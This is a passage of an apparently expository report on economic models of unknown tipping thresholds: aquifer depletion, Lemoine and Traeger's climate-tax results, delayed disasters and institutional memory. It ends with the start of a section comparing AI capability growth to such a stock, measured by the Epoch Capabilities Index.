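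If the range widens further, to 40 to 120, the best stopping level rises back to 80. The threshold might now be much closer, but the range covers twice as many units, so each unit is only half as likely to contain it, and entering the range becomes worthwhile. A planner who knows the threshold also stops at 80 but runs no risk, while the planner with this range runs a 50 percent risk of crossing it. Brozović and Schlenker reported a similar pattern in 2011, with precaution rising and then falling as uncertainty grows.

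So far the stock has moved only as the planner directs, but real stocks also move for other reasons, such as a drought that lowers the water table while the pumps are off. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) studies a reserve that fluctuates at random while a planner draws from it, with disaster following if the reserve falls to an unknown level. The planner must track both the current reserve and the lowest it has ever been. While the reserve is above its historic low, there is no immediate danger, and the planner learns nothing about the threshold. But random losses can push the reserve to a new low without the planner choosing it, so replacing what one uses no longer guarantees safety.

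Décamps and colleagues find three possibilities when the reserve stands at its historic low. In one, the planner lets the reserve grow to a level that depends on that low and draws only on the excess, which in effect keeps a cushion against bad luck. In another, the planner takes a large amount at once, bringing the reserve down to a chosen level, and then follows the cushion policy.

In the third, no best policy exists. The planner would like to take a large amount at once, but can't know beforehand whether this would cross the threshold, and overshooting it might leave less to live on afterwards. Drawing the reserve down continuously avoids this problem, because the planner can react as soon as the system tips. Drawing it down faster is always slightly better, so the planner can get as close as desired to the ideal value but never reach it. This is partly a product of the mathematics, since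 real pumps have a top speed and the planner would presumably just run them at full power. Still, if disaster is bearable and the gains are large enough, the planner does best by drawing the reserve down quickly until it crosses the threshold.

### How much depends on discounting and the size of the loss

In the worked example, the loss of 20 is a yearly income of 1 divided by the discount rate, so the stopping level depends heavily on that rate.

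| Discount rate | Loss | Stopping level | Risk accepted by a planner at a safe 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 80 | 60% |
| 5% | 20 | 60 | 20% |
| 4% | 25 | 50 | none |
| 2% | 50 | 0 | none |

Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 4 percent cuts the risk of disaster from 20 percent to zero. Economists disagree about the rate by more than one percentage point, especially when the losses would fall on later generations, so for some problems a planner can't use the model to decide whether to go on.

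A low discount rate favours caution here because each step brings a single payment now, whereas a disaster destroys income for ever. It would not if the benefits were also permanent. Suppose each unit of stock permanently raises yearly income by 0.025, and yearly income at a stock of 60 is 1. At a 5 percent rate, the extra unit is worth 0.5 and the loss from a disaster is 20. At 2 percent, these figures are 1.25 and 50. The ratio is the same, so the planner stops at 60 whatever the rate. A lower rate makes the planner more careful only to the extent that the harm would outlast the benefit. Concern for the long term is therefore not enough reason to stop earlier if the benefits of going further are expected to be permanent.

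The size of the loss also matters. In the aquifer model, an irreversible disaster destroys only the aquifer, so the loss can never exceed what the aquifer is worth. Tsur and Zemel show that some risk is then always worth taking when starting from a full aquifer. If a disaster also imposes costs elsewhere, the loss can be much larger. In *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation*, Tsur and Zemel (1994) consider a river that supplies farms and supports a species of fish. If the water falls too low, the fish die out. Farming continues, but society bears a penalty for the extinction.

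A manager who knows how much water the fish need takes the water and sacrifices the fish if the penalty is below a certain size, and stops at the critical level if it is above that size. When the critical level is unknown, the manager stops progressively sooner as the penalty grows, and the interval of inaction widens. With a large enough penalty, the interval stretches from the risk-free steady state to a full river, and it is never worth drawing the river below its lowest level so far.

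If the loss is infinite, every policy with any chance of disaster has an expected value of minus infinity, so the model can't rank a one-in-a-million risk above a one-in-two risk. A finite but enormous loss avoids this problem, but it makes the decision depend on tiny probabilities. With a loss of 2 million in the worked example, a further unit is worthwhile only if its chance of containing the threshold is below one in 4 million. No one can estimate a probability that small for a threshold that nobody has crossed. In practice the planner stops, unless there is a strong argument from the mechanism itself that the next stretch can't contain the threshold.

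A planner who has reached 50 safely has no reason to retreat, however large the loss from a disaster would be. The risk of staying at 50 is zero, so the expected loss is also zero. This assumes that any disaster triggered by an earlier step would already have appeared.

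## What did Lemoine and Traeger find when they put numbers in?

The gains and losses in the stopping problem have so far been invented. The economists Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger put the same problem into a model of the world economy and climate to see how much an unknown temperature threshold should change climate policy. Their study has two versions, a long working paper from 2012 and the article *Watch Your Step*, published in 2014.

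Lemoine and Traeger started from DICE, a model that William Nordhaus first built in 1992 and the US government has used to estimate the cost of carbon emissions. In DICE, production emits carbon dioxide, the gas accumulates and warms the planet, and warming destroys a share of output. Each year a planner divides output among consumption, investment and emission cuts. The main result is a carbon tax, which along the best path equals the *social cost of carbon*, the present value of all future damage from emitting one more tonne.

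Ordinary DICE has no thresholds, and its climate changes smoothly and reversibly. Lemoine and Traeger added a temperature threshold. Crossing it permanently changes how the climate works in one of two ways. In the first, feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost grow stronger, so doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 4, 5 or 6°C instead of 3°C. In the second, oceans and forests absorb carbon dioxide 25, 50 or 75 percent more slowly. In each run, the planner faces only one of these changes and knows its effects, but not the temperature that would trigger it.

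### Two worlds and two channels

The model has one value function for the world after tipping, V₁, and another for the world before it, V₀. Each gives the best achievable welfare from a state S, which records capital, carbon dioxide, temperature and the date:

V₁(S) = max { u + β · E[ V₁(S′) ] }

V₀(S) = max { u + β · E[ (1 − h) · V₀(S′) + h · V₁(S′) ] }

Here u is this year's welfare, β discounts the future, S′ is next year's state, and E averages over random variation in the weather. The hazard h is the chance of crossing the threshold during the year. Tipping is irreversible, so Lemoine and Traeger solve the first equation on its own and then substitute the solution into the second. They can therefore calculate the loss from tipping, V₀ − V₁, within the model, taking into account how well the planner adapts afterwards. Earlier models of climate catastrophe used an assumed loss instead.

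The prior is uniform between the record temperature T and an upper bound T̄. If next year's temperature T′ is higher than T but below the bound, the hazard is

h = (T′ − T) / (T̄ − T)

The hazard is zero if the temperature does not rise. In the main runs T̄ is 4.27°C. Warming had reached 0.73°C by 2005, so the threshold's expected position was then 2.5°C. A year that adds 0.02°C carries a risk of about 0.6 percent if it starts from 0.73°C and 1.1 percent if it starts from 2.5°C. The hazard follows the underlying temperature, so one unusually hot year neither triggers the disaster nor shows that a level is safe.

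The threshold changes the cost of emitting one more tonne in two ways. Leaving discounting and random weather aside, the addition is

h · (harm from the tonne after tipping − harm from it before) + (rise in h) · (V₀ − V₁)

Lemoine and Traeger call the first term the *differential welfare impact*. It arises because a tonne emitted today will still be in the air if the climate tips, and may do more harm after tipping than in the present climate. The second term, the *marginal hazard effect*, is the extra chance of tipping that the tonne causes, multiplied by the whole loss.

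The two effects can work in opposite directions. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of a heavily indebted country. Further borrowing makes a debt crisis more likely, which is a reason to borrow less. But if creditors would write off part of the debt in a crisis, as they did for Greece in 2011, each extra euro borrowed costs the country less after the crisis than before it, and this favors more borrowing.

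In the climate runs, the two effects together raise the tax, almost entirely through the chance of tipping. The differential welfare impact is so small that Lemoine and Traeger leave it off their graph. The largest part of the increase comes from the way today's emissions raise the risk of tipping in later years. V₀ already includes this effect, which is separate from the two terms for the current year.

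### The tax and the peak temperature

In the 2012 working paper, the best carbon tax for 2015 is close to $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide when there is no threshold. A threshold with the strongest feedback effect raises it to $13.5, and one with the strongest carbon-sink effect raises it to $14. The table below shows the effect on peak warming. Its last column gives the chance, as judged in 2005, that the threshold lies below the peak, calculated directly from the uniform prior.

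| Danger the planner allows for | Peak warming if nothing tips | Chance of crossing the threshold on the way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3°C | 73% |
| Weak feedback | 3.0°C | 64% |
| Strong feedback | 2.8°C | 58% |
| Weak carbon sink | 3.2°C | 70% |
| Strong carbon sink | 3.0°C | 64% |

Even the most cautious of these plans is more likely than not to tip the climate. The planner accepts this because tipping leaves a damaged but working economy, most of the loss is far in the future, and avoiding it would be expensive now. The results would probably be different for a disaster that ends everything.

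The published article's results are broadly similar. It reports that possible tipping lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C and emphasizes that the effect on the tax grows over time. In the working paper, the proportional increase in the tax is greatest shortly after 2050 for tipping that weakens carbon sinks and shortly after 2100 for tipping that strengthens feedbacks. The timing differs because of what the planner can still do after tipping. If feedbacks strengthen while there is little carbon dioxide in the air, sharp cuts in emissions can limit the extra warming, but later it is too late for that. Weakened carbon sinks do harm even early on, because the land and sea may then release carbon for a time whatever the planner does.

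### A wider prior and a dislike of guesswork

Nobody knows where the upper bound should be, so Lemoine and Traeger varied it from 3 to 9°C. At 3°C, the 2015 tax rises to as much as $16.5 and warming peaks just above 2.5°C. As the bound rises, the tax and the temperature path approach those of a planner who ignores thresholds, because each further bit of warming is less likely to cross the threshold. Under the hazard formula, the next 0.1°C of warming from the 2005 temperature has a 4.4 percent chance of crossing it with a bound of 3°C, 2.8 percent with 4.27°C and 1.2 percent with 9°C.

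Lemoine and Traeger describe the higher bounds as more diffuse priors, but raising the bound also raises the expected threshold from about 1.9°C to 4.9°C. The planner therefore becomes more optimistic as well as less certain, so the fading effect is not good evidence that uncertainty alone justifies a lower tax. Widening the prior in both directions around 2.5°C would be a cleaner test.

They also considered *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of gambles whose odds are uncertain, as they are for the threshold. An ambiguity-averse planner gives extra weight to the danger of tipping. For a feedback danger of moderate strength, even extreme aversion raises the tax by only 6 percent in 2015 and 12 percent in 2050. For a moderate carbon-sink danger, it raises the tax by 6 and 7 percent in those years.

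Aversion can raise or lower spending on prevention. An averse planner will pay more to avoid tipping, but money spent on prevention leaves the planner poorer if the climate tips anyway. The first consideration outweighs the second when the yearly hazard is small, as it is here, but with a large hazard the second can outweigh the first, and the planner spends less on prevention. *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) treats the question separately. *The Economics of Tipping Points*, a review (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024), summarises that paper's result as a slightly higher tax.

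The choice of prior matters. Ambiguity aversion changes how much the planner dislikes the risk under a given prior, and even extreme aversion moves the tax less than changing the prior by lowering the bound to 3°C.

### A plateau that slow warming removes

In the simple models, a planner who reaches the stopping level stays there. Lemoine and Traeger found that whether the planner stays depends on how quickly the stock responds.

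Suppose first that temperature responds at once to the carbon dioxide in the air. At the record temperature, the next tonne might do $40 of damage, of which $25 is the added risk of crossing the threshold. The last tonne emitted did only $15 of damage, because it brought the temperature to a level already known to be safe. If avoiding a tonne costs $30, the planner avoids the next one but not the last one, and the temperature stays where it is. It stays there until the cost of avoiding a tonne, which falls steadily in DICE, drops below $15. This is the interval of inaction again, but with changing costs. In a version of the model without delayed warming, the best policy holds the temperature constant for most of a century, at the highest level known to be safe.

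In the full model, warming lags behind the carbon dioxide, so the temperature climbs to a peak and then declines instead of staying on a plateau. It peaks only when the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is already falling. To hold the temperature at its peak, the planner would have to let emissions rise again just as cutting them becomes cheaper, which is usually not worthwhile. One more tonne also changes next year's temperature very little, so the jump from $15 to $40 shrinks. The planner cannot stop the warming immediately, and the temperature may still cross the threshold after carbon dioxide concentrations stop rising.

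This may not describe the real climate well. *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?* (Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2020) compared economic models with 256 combinations of models from climate science. In the scientific models, the warming from a burst of emissions peaks after about ten years and then stays level. In the 2013 version of DICE the peak takes 55 years, and in the 2016 version it takes 180. The oceans warm slowly, but they also slowly remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the two effects on temperature almost cancel.

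In a related dispute, *Steering the Climate System* (Lemoine and Rudik, 2017) argued that policymakers can use the climate's inertia to delay cutting emissions. Mattauch, Matthews and colleagues (2020) objected in a comment that there is no substantial lag between emissions and warming. In their reply, Lemoine and Rudik (2020) conceded that their temperature model contains simplifications but maintained that these do not change the conclusion, and they put the resulting reduction in the initial tax at 42 percent.

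If warming settles within a decade or so, a planner who ends net emissions can hold the temperature roughly where it is, and a long plateau looks possible again. So the plateau may vanish more because of how DICE models the climate than because of how the climate behaves. The reasoning behind the result still applies to any stock that keeps rising long after the planner tries to stop it.

### Several thresholds at once

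The climate probably has more than one threshold, and crossing one may bring others closer. In *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) combined the feedback and carbon-sink tipping points with a third, which makes economic damage rise with the cube of temperature instead of the square. The planner needs a separate value function for each combination of tipping points that may already have been crossed, so there are eight value functions instead of two.

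They gave each threshold the same uniform prior and raised the upper bound to 7.8°C. With three thresholds in that range, the planner again expects to meet the first at 2.5°C. Without thresholds, the 2015 tax is $5.7 a tonne, lower than in the earlier study because Lemoine and Traeger removed an allowance for catastrophes that Nordhaus had built into ordinary damage. With all three thresholds, the tax is $11, and peak warming falls from close to 4°C to just below 3°C.

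Taken separately, the three dangers would add $2.4, $1.5 and $1.1 to the tax. Their sum is only slightly less than the joint increase of $5.3, so the interactions matter little in 2015, though by 2050 they add 30 percent to the increase. Tipping one part of the system makes the others more likely to tip or more harmful, which raises the tax. This is offset because cutting emissions to avoid one threshold also helps to avoid the rest, so the planner doesn't have to pay for each separately. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), confirms that the tax nearly doubles and that peak warming falls by about 1°C. It also finds that delaying the best policy until mid-century costs nearly 150 percent more because of the three thresholds.

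*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016), by Yongyang Cai and two colleagues, reached a far larger figure. It considered five interacting dangers, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Accounting for them raised the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116 a tonne, and the best policy ended emissions by mid-century.

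The gap has several causes, among them different assumptions about attitudes to risk. One lies in the kind of model. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, gives the yearly chance of tipping in the framework behind that study as

1 − exp( −λ · max{0, T − T₀} )

where T₀ is a temperature below which nothing tips and λ sets how fast the danger grows above it. This is a hazard-rate model, so holding the temperature steady above T₀ doesn't remove the danger, and the planner has more reason to keep warming low.

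The two approaches can also lead to different policies after tipping. In Cai's basic version with a single danger, tipping takes away a share of output, and the social cost of carbon drops at once because there is no more tipping to prevent. In Lemoine and Traeger's feedback case, tipping makes further emissions more harmful, so the planner cuts them sharply. Cai notes that with several dangers, passing one threshold can also raise the social cost of carbon if it makes the others more likely.

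More recent work has tried to tie the dangers to physical processes. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, combined existing models of eight tipping points. Together, the tipping points raise the expected social cost of carbon by about 25 percent, from $52 to $65 a tonne, and the interactions between them cancel almost exactly. Across all the assumptions they tried, the cost at least doubles in roughly a tenth of runs. Dietz and colleagues criticise earlier studies for unrealistic devices such as a sudden jump in the climate's sensitivity, which is how Lemoine and Traeger represent the feedback danger. But their list of tipping points is incomplete, and Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, agree with their critics that the figures are probably too low.

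The dollar amounts in the original study are out of date. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which presents the 2023 version of DICE, puts the social cost of carbon for 2020 at $50 a tonne on the best path. That version also has a new climate module, adapted from a simple model that climate scientists use. Later studies support the finding that possible tipping should raise the tax, but their estimates of the increase range from a quarter to nearly eightfold.

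### How much rests on the prior

Critics mainly object that such figures depend on a prior that nobody can check. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) warns against treating the increase in the social cost of carbon as a universal multiplier, because it depends on how the modeller calibrates the hazard. Li and colleagues likewise say that the choice of hazard function is often subjective.

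They give an example in which a different prior reverses one of the main results. In Gerlagh and Liski (2018), the annual hazard is either zero or a positive constant, and the planner doesn't know which. As in Ord's example, the planner grows more optimistic with time. If the odds start even and the possible hazard is 2 percent a year, the probability that there is any danger falls to 27 percent after fifty quiet years, and the best carbon tax rises more slowly than the economy. Under Lemoine and Traeger's uniform prior, the tax rises faster than the economy.

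Lemoine and Traeger call threshold distributions "guesstimates" by necessity. They defend the uniform prior by arguing that science can't yet single out one temperature as a likelier threshold than another close to it. They respond to the criticism by testing different upper bounds and degrees of ambiguity aversion. These change the size of the effect, but the possibility of tipping raises the 2015 tax in every test. However, every test keeps the uniform shape, so the hazard per degree always rises as warming proceeds. The tests therefore support a higher tax today much better than they support a tax that keeps rising further above the tax in a world without thresholds.

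## What changes if the disaster comes only after a delay?

The report has so far assumed that the effects of crossing a threshold appear at once, so a planner could treat any level reached without harm as safe. But some thresholds have delayed effects. The Greenland ice sheet may have a temperature threshold beyond which catastrophic melting is inevitable, but the melting would come so late that nobody knows whether warming passed that point in the 1970s or has yet to reach it. Ecologists use the term extinction debt for species that are still alive but already doomed by habitat loss. In cases like these, the absence of harm so far may mean that past steps were safe, or only that their consequences have not arrived yet.

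Liski and Salanié add this doubt to the unknown-threshold model by separating the *triggering* of a disaster from its *occurrence*. They compare the planner to a skater on ice that gets thinner further from the shore. The first crack triggers the disaster, but the ice holds for a while and the skater can turn back. When the ice breaks, the damage depends on how far the skater is from the shore. Unlike a real skater, who might hear the crack, the planner in the model never observes the triggering, only the disaster itself.

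### The legacy of the past

Let M(t) be the record level at time t, and T(S) the date on which the stock first passed level S. A triggered disaster arrives at a constant rate of α a year, so the average delay is 1/α years. The probability, judged from the original prior, that no disaster has occurred by time t is

p(t) = 1 − F(M(t)) + ∫ e^(−α(t − T(S))) dF(S), with the integral running over every S below M(t).

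The first part, 1 − F(M(t)), covers the cases in which the threshold still lies ahead. The integral covers those in which the stock has crossed it but the disaster has not yet arrived, which becomes less likely the longer ago the crossing was. The *legacy of the past* is the probability that a disaster is already under way, given that none has occurred:

π(t) = 1 − [1 − F(M(t))] / p(t)

Without a delay the integral vanishes, the legacy is zero, and the update is ordinary truncation.

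The planner in the earlier example has a uniform prior from 0 to 100 and a safe record at 50, so moving to 60 carries a 20 percent risk of crossing the threshold. If disaster follows a crossing after ten years on average, α is 0.1. When the planner moves to 60 in a day, too little time has passed to learn whether the threshold was crossed, so the legacy is 20 percent.

After ten quiet years, the legacy has fallen to 8.4 percent. A triggered disaster has about a 37 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years, so "crossed but still quiet" has a probability of 7.4 percent, against 80 percent for "never crossed". The legacy is therefore 7.4 out of 87.4, or 8.4 percent. If the planner instead spends those ten years climbing steadily from 50 to 60, some of the crossings would be very recent, so "crossed but still quiet" has a probability of 12.6 percent and the legacy is 13.6 percent.

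Two planners can therefore both have a stock of 60 on the same day, with the same prior and no disaster so far, and face different dangers. Knowing the record level is no longer enough. The planner also needs to know when the stock reached each level, though in this model a single number, the legacy, captures all of that information.

The legacy also determines the current danger, because the yearly chance of disaster is α · π. This chance is 2 percent after the jump to 60. If the planner then stays put, it falls to 0.84 percent after ten years and 0.33 percent after twenty. A pause therefore lets the danger fade gradually. In the two older models, a pause either ends the danger at once (a legacy fixed at zero) or leaves it unchanged (a legacy fixed at one).

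As before, speed does not change the chance of crossing the threshold. With a delay, however, going slowly helps if the disaster would do more harm at a higher stock, because the stock will be lower if the disaster happens during the climb. It also helps if something other than the disaster itself might give a warning, which the model excludes. If neither is true, the delay strengthens the case for speed, because a fast planner can collect more of the gains before a pending disaster happens.

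### Two targets

How far to go now depends on two hypothetical situations, one in which the planner knows that no past step has triggered a disaster and another in which the planner knows that a disaster is on its way.

A planner who knows that nothing is under way should stop at a level called QE, where

ν(Q) = α/(α + δ) · λ(Q) · D(Q)

This is the stopping condition for immediate disasters with one added factor, α/(α + δ), where δ is the discount rate. The factor is the average present value of one unit of loss that arrives after the random delay. The worked example has a gain of 0.5 per unit and a loss of 20. With α = 0.1 and a 5 percent discount rate, the factor is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, so the loss counts as 13.3 and the target rises from 60 to 73.

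| Average delay | Target QE at a 5% discount rate | Target QE at a 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 |
| 10 years | 73 | 17 |
| 50 years | 89 | 50 |
| 100 years | 93 | 67 |

(At 2 percent, the loss is 50 instead of 20.) In the lower rows, the disaster comes later but is no less likely or severe. With a delay of a century, even the more patient planner accepts a two-in-three chance of causing it. Anyone who thinks harm to later generations should count in full will reject these higher targets, and will need another way to compare a gain today with a disaster that other people suffer later.

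The second target, QD, is the level to aim for when a disaster is certain but has not yet come:

ν(Q) = α/(α + δ) · D′(Q)

The hazard drops out because the planner can no longer cause or prevent the disaster. D′(Q) is the extra damage the disaster does for each extra unit of stock present when it arrives. If the damage is the same at every stock, D′ is zero and the planner should act as if there were no danger. If the damage grows steeply with the stock, the planner should reduce the stock before the disaster arrives.

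The best kind of policy depends on the order of these two targets, and Liski and Salanié prove one theorem for each order. Both theorems still assume that the hazard never falls.

### When worry leads to more exploration

Suppose that QE is below QD, as it is when a smaller stock would do little to soften the disaster. A planner who starts below QE should then never reduce the stock. It rises to a level somewhere between the two targets and stays there. At the stopping level,

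ν(Q) = α/(α + δ) · [ (1 − π) · λ(Q) · D(Q) + π · D′(Q) ]

The bracket averages the expected harm from another unit in the two imaginary situations, with the legacy as the weight on the second. Another unit might trigger the disaster if nothing is under way, but it can only worsen a disaster that is already coming. When the second effect is smaller, a larger legacy lowers the expected harm from going on, so the planner goes further. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism.

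In the worked example, the damage is 20 at every stock level, so the second term is zero and QD is infinite. The planner should stop at 73 if the legacy is zero on reaching that level, at 79 if it is 20 percent, and at 87 if it is 50 percent. The planner creates some of that legacy by raising the stock, and creates more by raising it faster. Starting from a safe stock of 50, a planner who can add at most half a unit a year should stop at about 78. One who can add a unit a year should stop at about 83, by which point there is a 36 percent chance that a disaster is under way. A planner who can add two units a year should never stop, which makes disaster certain.

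Liski and Salanié prove a more general version of this for a carbon budget of unknown size. If the initial legacy is above a critical level, the planner should emit as fast as possible for ever. Below that level, the planner should emit as fast as possible up to a finite total, and a larger initial legacy never lowers that total. So a country that reached its present cumulative emissions quickly may have reason to emit more from then on than one that reached the same level slowly.

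The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that nothing the planner does next can stop the disaster or change it. If lowering the stock could still prevent the disaster, giving up would be a mistake. The reasoning also gives anyone who profits from continuing a motive to believe that it is already too late, and that belief is hard to refute because nobody can observe whether the disaster has been triggered.

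### Retreat first, advance later

If QD is below QE, a planner with a large enough legacy should reduce the stock at once, to limit the damage from a disaster that may already have been triggered. If no disaster comes, the legacy fades, and with it the reason for holding back, so the planner increases the stock again. The planner stops at QE if the stock started below it, or at the previous record level if the stock was already above QE.

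Suppose, in a variant of the worked example, that the loss is still 20 at any stock up to 50, but each unit above 50 adds 5 to it, so a disaster at 60 causes a loss of 70. Removing a unit gives up the 0.5 it brought, and restoring it later brings 0.5 again. A new planner takes over just after a predecessor has jumped from a safe 50 to 60. With a legacy of 20 percent, the chance of disaster is 2 percent a year, so keeping one of the ten new units adds 0.10 a year to the expected loss. Doing without the unit for a year loses only about 0.035, which covers interest on the 0.5 and the small chance that a disaster comes before the planner can restore the unit. This is less than 0.10, so the planner should go back to 50.

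Keeping the units becomes the better choice only when the legacy has fallen to 5.6 percent, about fourteen and a half years after the jump. If the threshold did lie between 50 and 60, there is roughly a three-in-four chance that the disaster has come by then, in which case the loss is 20 instead of 70. If no disaster has come, the planner returns to 60 but does not go on to 61, because testing a new level is not worthwhile at these losses.

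None of the models without a delay produces this pattern. The retreat and the return are both part of one plan, and the only new information between them is that no disaster has happened. An observer might mistake the retreat for an admission that the jump was wrong, and the return for a failure to learn from it.

Liski and Salanié apply both theorems to a pandemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. In their model, a collapse reduces output by an amount that doesn't depend on how many people are infected, and causes extra deaths, whose number does. A planner who gives most weight to output is therefore in the fatalist case. In one simulation, the planner aims for 50 infected if no collapse is under way and 110 if one is certain. In another, the planner gives more weight to deaths and starts with 230 infected. Any positive legacy then justifies a complete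 lockdown, which the planner gradually relaxes until infections return to 230. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change this final level.

They suggest that such beliefs may explain why the Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19 despite having similar health systems and values. Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus uncontainable, which they read as a belief in a large legacy, while Finland and Norway acted as if the legacy were small. This fits their theorems only loosely. In the fatalist case, a small legacy leads the planner to halt the rise in infections earlier, but not to force infections down. In the other case, the planner locks down when the legacy is large. Explaining both Swedish leniency and Finnish strictness would probably require assuming that the countries also disagreed about how much a lockdown could achieve.

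Two people who are equally convinced that a disaster is under way can both reason correctly and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether a smaller stock would reduce the damage. For many problems, that question may be easier to investigate than the location of the threshold.

### When the people in charge change

With a long delay, the people who take a risky step may not be the ones who deal with its consequences. Guillouet and Martimort (2024) study this in a closely related model in *Acting in the Darkness*. Crossing an unseen threshold raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which ends all further benefits whatever the size of the stock. The stock can only grow, so retreat is impossible.

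A revised version of *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) gives an example in which the planner is 90 percent sure that the threshold was at zero and has already been crossed. Otherwise, the threshold is at 10. If the threshold has already been crossed, the catastrophe comes after one year on average. A planner who ignored the future would add 2 units of stock a year. The best plan starts at 1.85 units a year, whereas a planner who knew that the threshold was at 10 would start at 0.59. After about five years without a catastrophe, the probability that the threshold was at zero has dropped to about 6 percent. The uncertain planner has by then used up more of the ten units than the informed one, so it is now best for the uncertain planner to add stock more slowly than the informed one. The uncertain planner advances first and becomes careful later because holding back early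 would not help if the catastrophe was already coming.

The 2024 version replaces the single planner with a long line of decision-makers, each in charge for only a moment. If they can see everything their predecessors did, they can work out the legacy and follow the best plan. If they see only the current stock, and cannot tell when a predecessor has departed from the expected policy, they act too cautiously. When successors can see an unusually large step, they become more pessimistic about what is already under way, and so more willing to take large steps themselves. This gives each decision-maker one motive for acting boldly, which disappears when successors cannot see the step. Everyone then expects low activity, infers that the threshold is probably still ahead, and keeps activity low. Guillouet and Martimort offer this as a foundation for the precautionary principle, the rule that people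 should hold back when they do not know what their actions will do. Their simulations suggest that the excess caution makes outcomes only slightly worse.

A different kind of forgetting has the opposite effect. In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), each new office-holder starts with the same fixed belief about whether the threshold has already been crossed, and ignores the years that have passed without a disaster. If that belief is too pessimistic, office-holders become fatalistic and act too aggressively early on. A temporary cap on early activity then helps, at least when the furthest possible threshold is quite near or quite distant. If the belief is too optimistic, a minimum level of activity may help instead.

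One result explains why forgetful institutions are already too careful and the other explains why they need a limit, so together they don't make a general case for caution. Both results show that records are valuable. Once there is a delay, a successor cannot work out the danger from the level of the stock alone, and also needs to know how quickly the stock reached that level and how long it has stayed there.

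### Inertia instead of a hidden trigger

A disaster may also come late because the planner's stock acts on something else that responds slowly. *Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020) models this possibility. In its climate example, as the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019) explains, higher temperatures build up stress in the environment, and the stress can trigger a catastrophe even after the temperature has stopped rising. Disaster follows as soon as the stress crosses a threshold. If none has happened, the planner can therefore be sure that none has already been triggered, and the remaining risk comes from future stress.

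This resembles the delayed warming in Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, and its difference from a hidden trigger matters a great deal for the decision to retreat. Suppose that stress is measured on the same scale as the stock and closes the gap between them at a rate of a tenth a year. After a jump from 50 to 60, stress climbs from 50 towards 60 and reaches 56.3 after ten years. If nothing has happened by then, the threshold must be above 56.3, and the remaining rise to 60 carries a risk of 8.4 percent under the uniform prior. This equals the legacy in the hidden-trigger example after ten years. The figures also match at every other date, and for the slow climb, where both are 13.6 percent.

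As long as the planner stays at 60, they cannot tell from the record whether the delay comes from inertia or a hidden trigger, so they have to study the mechanism behind it. If the cause is inertia, lowering the stock to 56 eliminates the danger. If it is a hidden trigger, lowering the stock leaves the 8.4 percent chance of disaster unchanged and can at most reduce the damage. A planner who mistakes inertia for a hidden trigger may give up on preventing a disaster that is still avoidable. One who makes the opposite mistake may make sacrifices to lower the stock without making disaster any less likely.

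In Crépin and Nævdal's model, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens can take any value from zero to one, and the best policy can depend on the path already taken. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, they acknowledge that the approach is less suited to complicated systems where many interacting factors affect the risk.

### Which assumptions carry the results

The delay in Liski and Salanié's model is memoryless, so a disaster triggered twenty years ago is no closer to arriving than one triggered yesterday. They chose this to make the problem solvable, and it lets a single number summarise the timing of all past steps. It also means the legacy starts to fall on the first quiet day. If every disaster took exactly ten years to arrive, the legacy after the jump to 60 would stay at 20 percent for ten years and then drop to zero. The quiet years before then would provide no evidence,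 and a planner would do well to take a step, wait ten years, and then decide on the next.

A more serious problem is that the planner has to know the average delay, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this for a disaster that has never happened. Suppose the planner thinks the average is equally likely to be 10 years or 100 years. Thirty quiet years after the jump, the legacy is 9 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for a planner who is sure the average is 10 years. The less certain planner has mostly learned from the quiet years that a disaster, if one is on the way, is a slow one. Confidence that old steps have proved safe is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of the delay, which the theorems take as given.

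The delay also doesn't depend on what the planner does. A stock far beyond the threshold brings the disaster no sooner than one just past it, and reducing the stock doesn't postpone it. In hazard-rate models, a lower stock usually does delay the disaster, as Liski and Salanié point out. Even a planner who is sure that disaster is coming then has a reason to limit the stock, which somewhat weakens the case for fatalism.

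Finally, the model has only one threshold. A fatalist planner continues because the disaster has probably been triggered already, and further steps can't trigger it again. This reasoning fails if other thresholds lie ahead, each with its own disaster. The factor 1 − π reduces the expected damage from crossing a threshold that may already have been crossed, but it should not reduce the expected damage from crossing the next one. The planner can ignore later thresholds only if the first disaster would leave nothing for a second to destroy. In the climate, the ice sheets, the permafrost and the forests may each have their own threshold, so having probably crossed one is a poor reason to stop worrying about the rest.

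## Does AI capability behave like the stock in these models?

In the economists' models, danger depends on one number, the level of a stock. A planner raises the stock in small steps towards a single fixed threshold and can stop anywhere without further risk. Unless the disaster is delayed, the planner finds out at once when a step has gone too far. An aquifer fits this description fairly well. AI capability fits only parts of it, and the differences change the advice that follows from the models.

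### Measuring the stock

The best single measure available is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI builds it by combining models' scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, into one scale of general capability. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. In September 2026, it fitted a straight line to the scores of models that had set a record on release, beginning with the first reasoning models of September 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. The record rose by 14 points a year over this period, compared with 6 points a year among earlier models.

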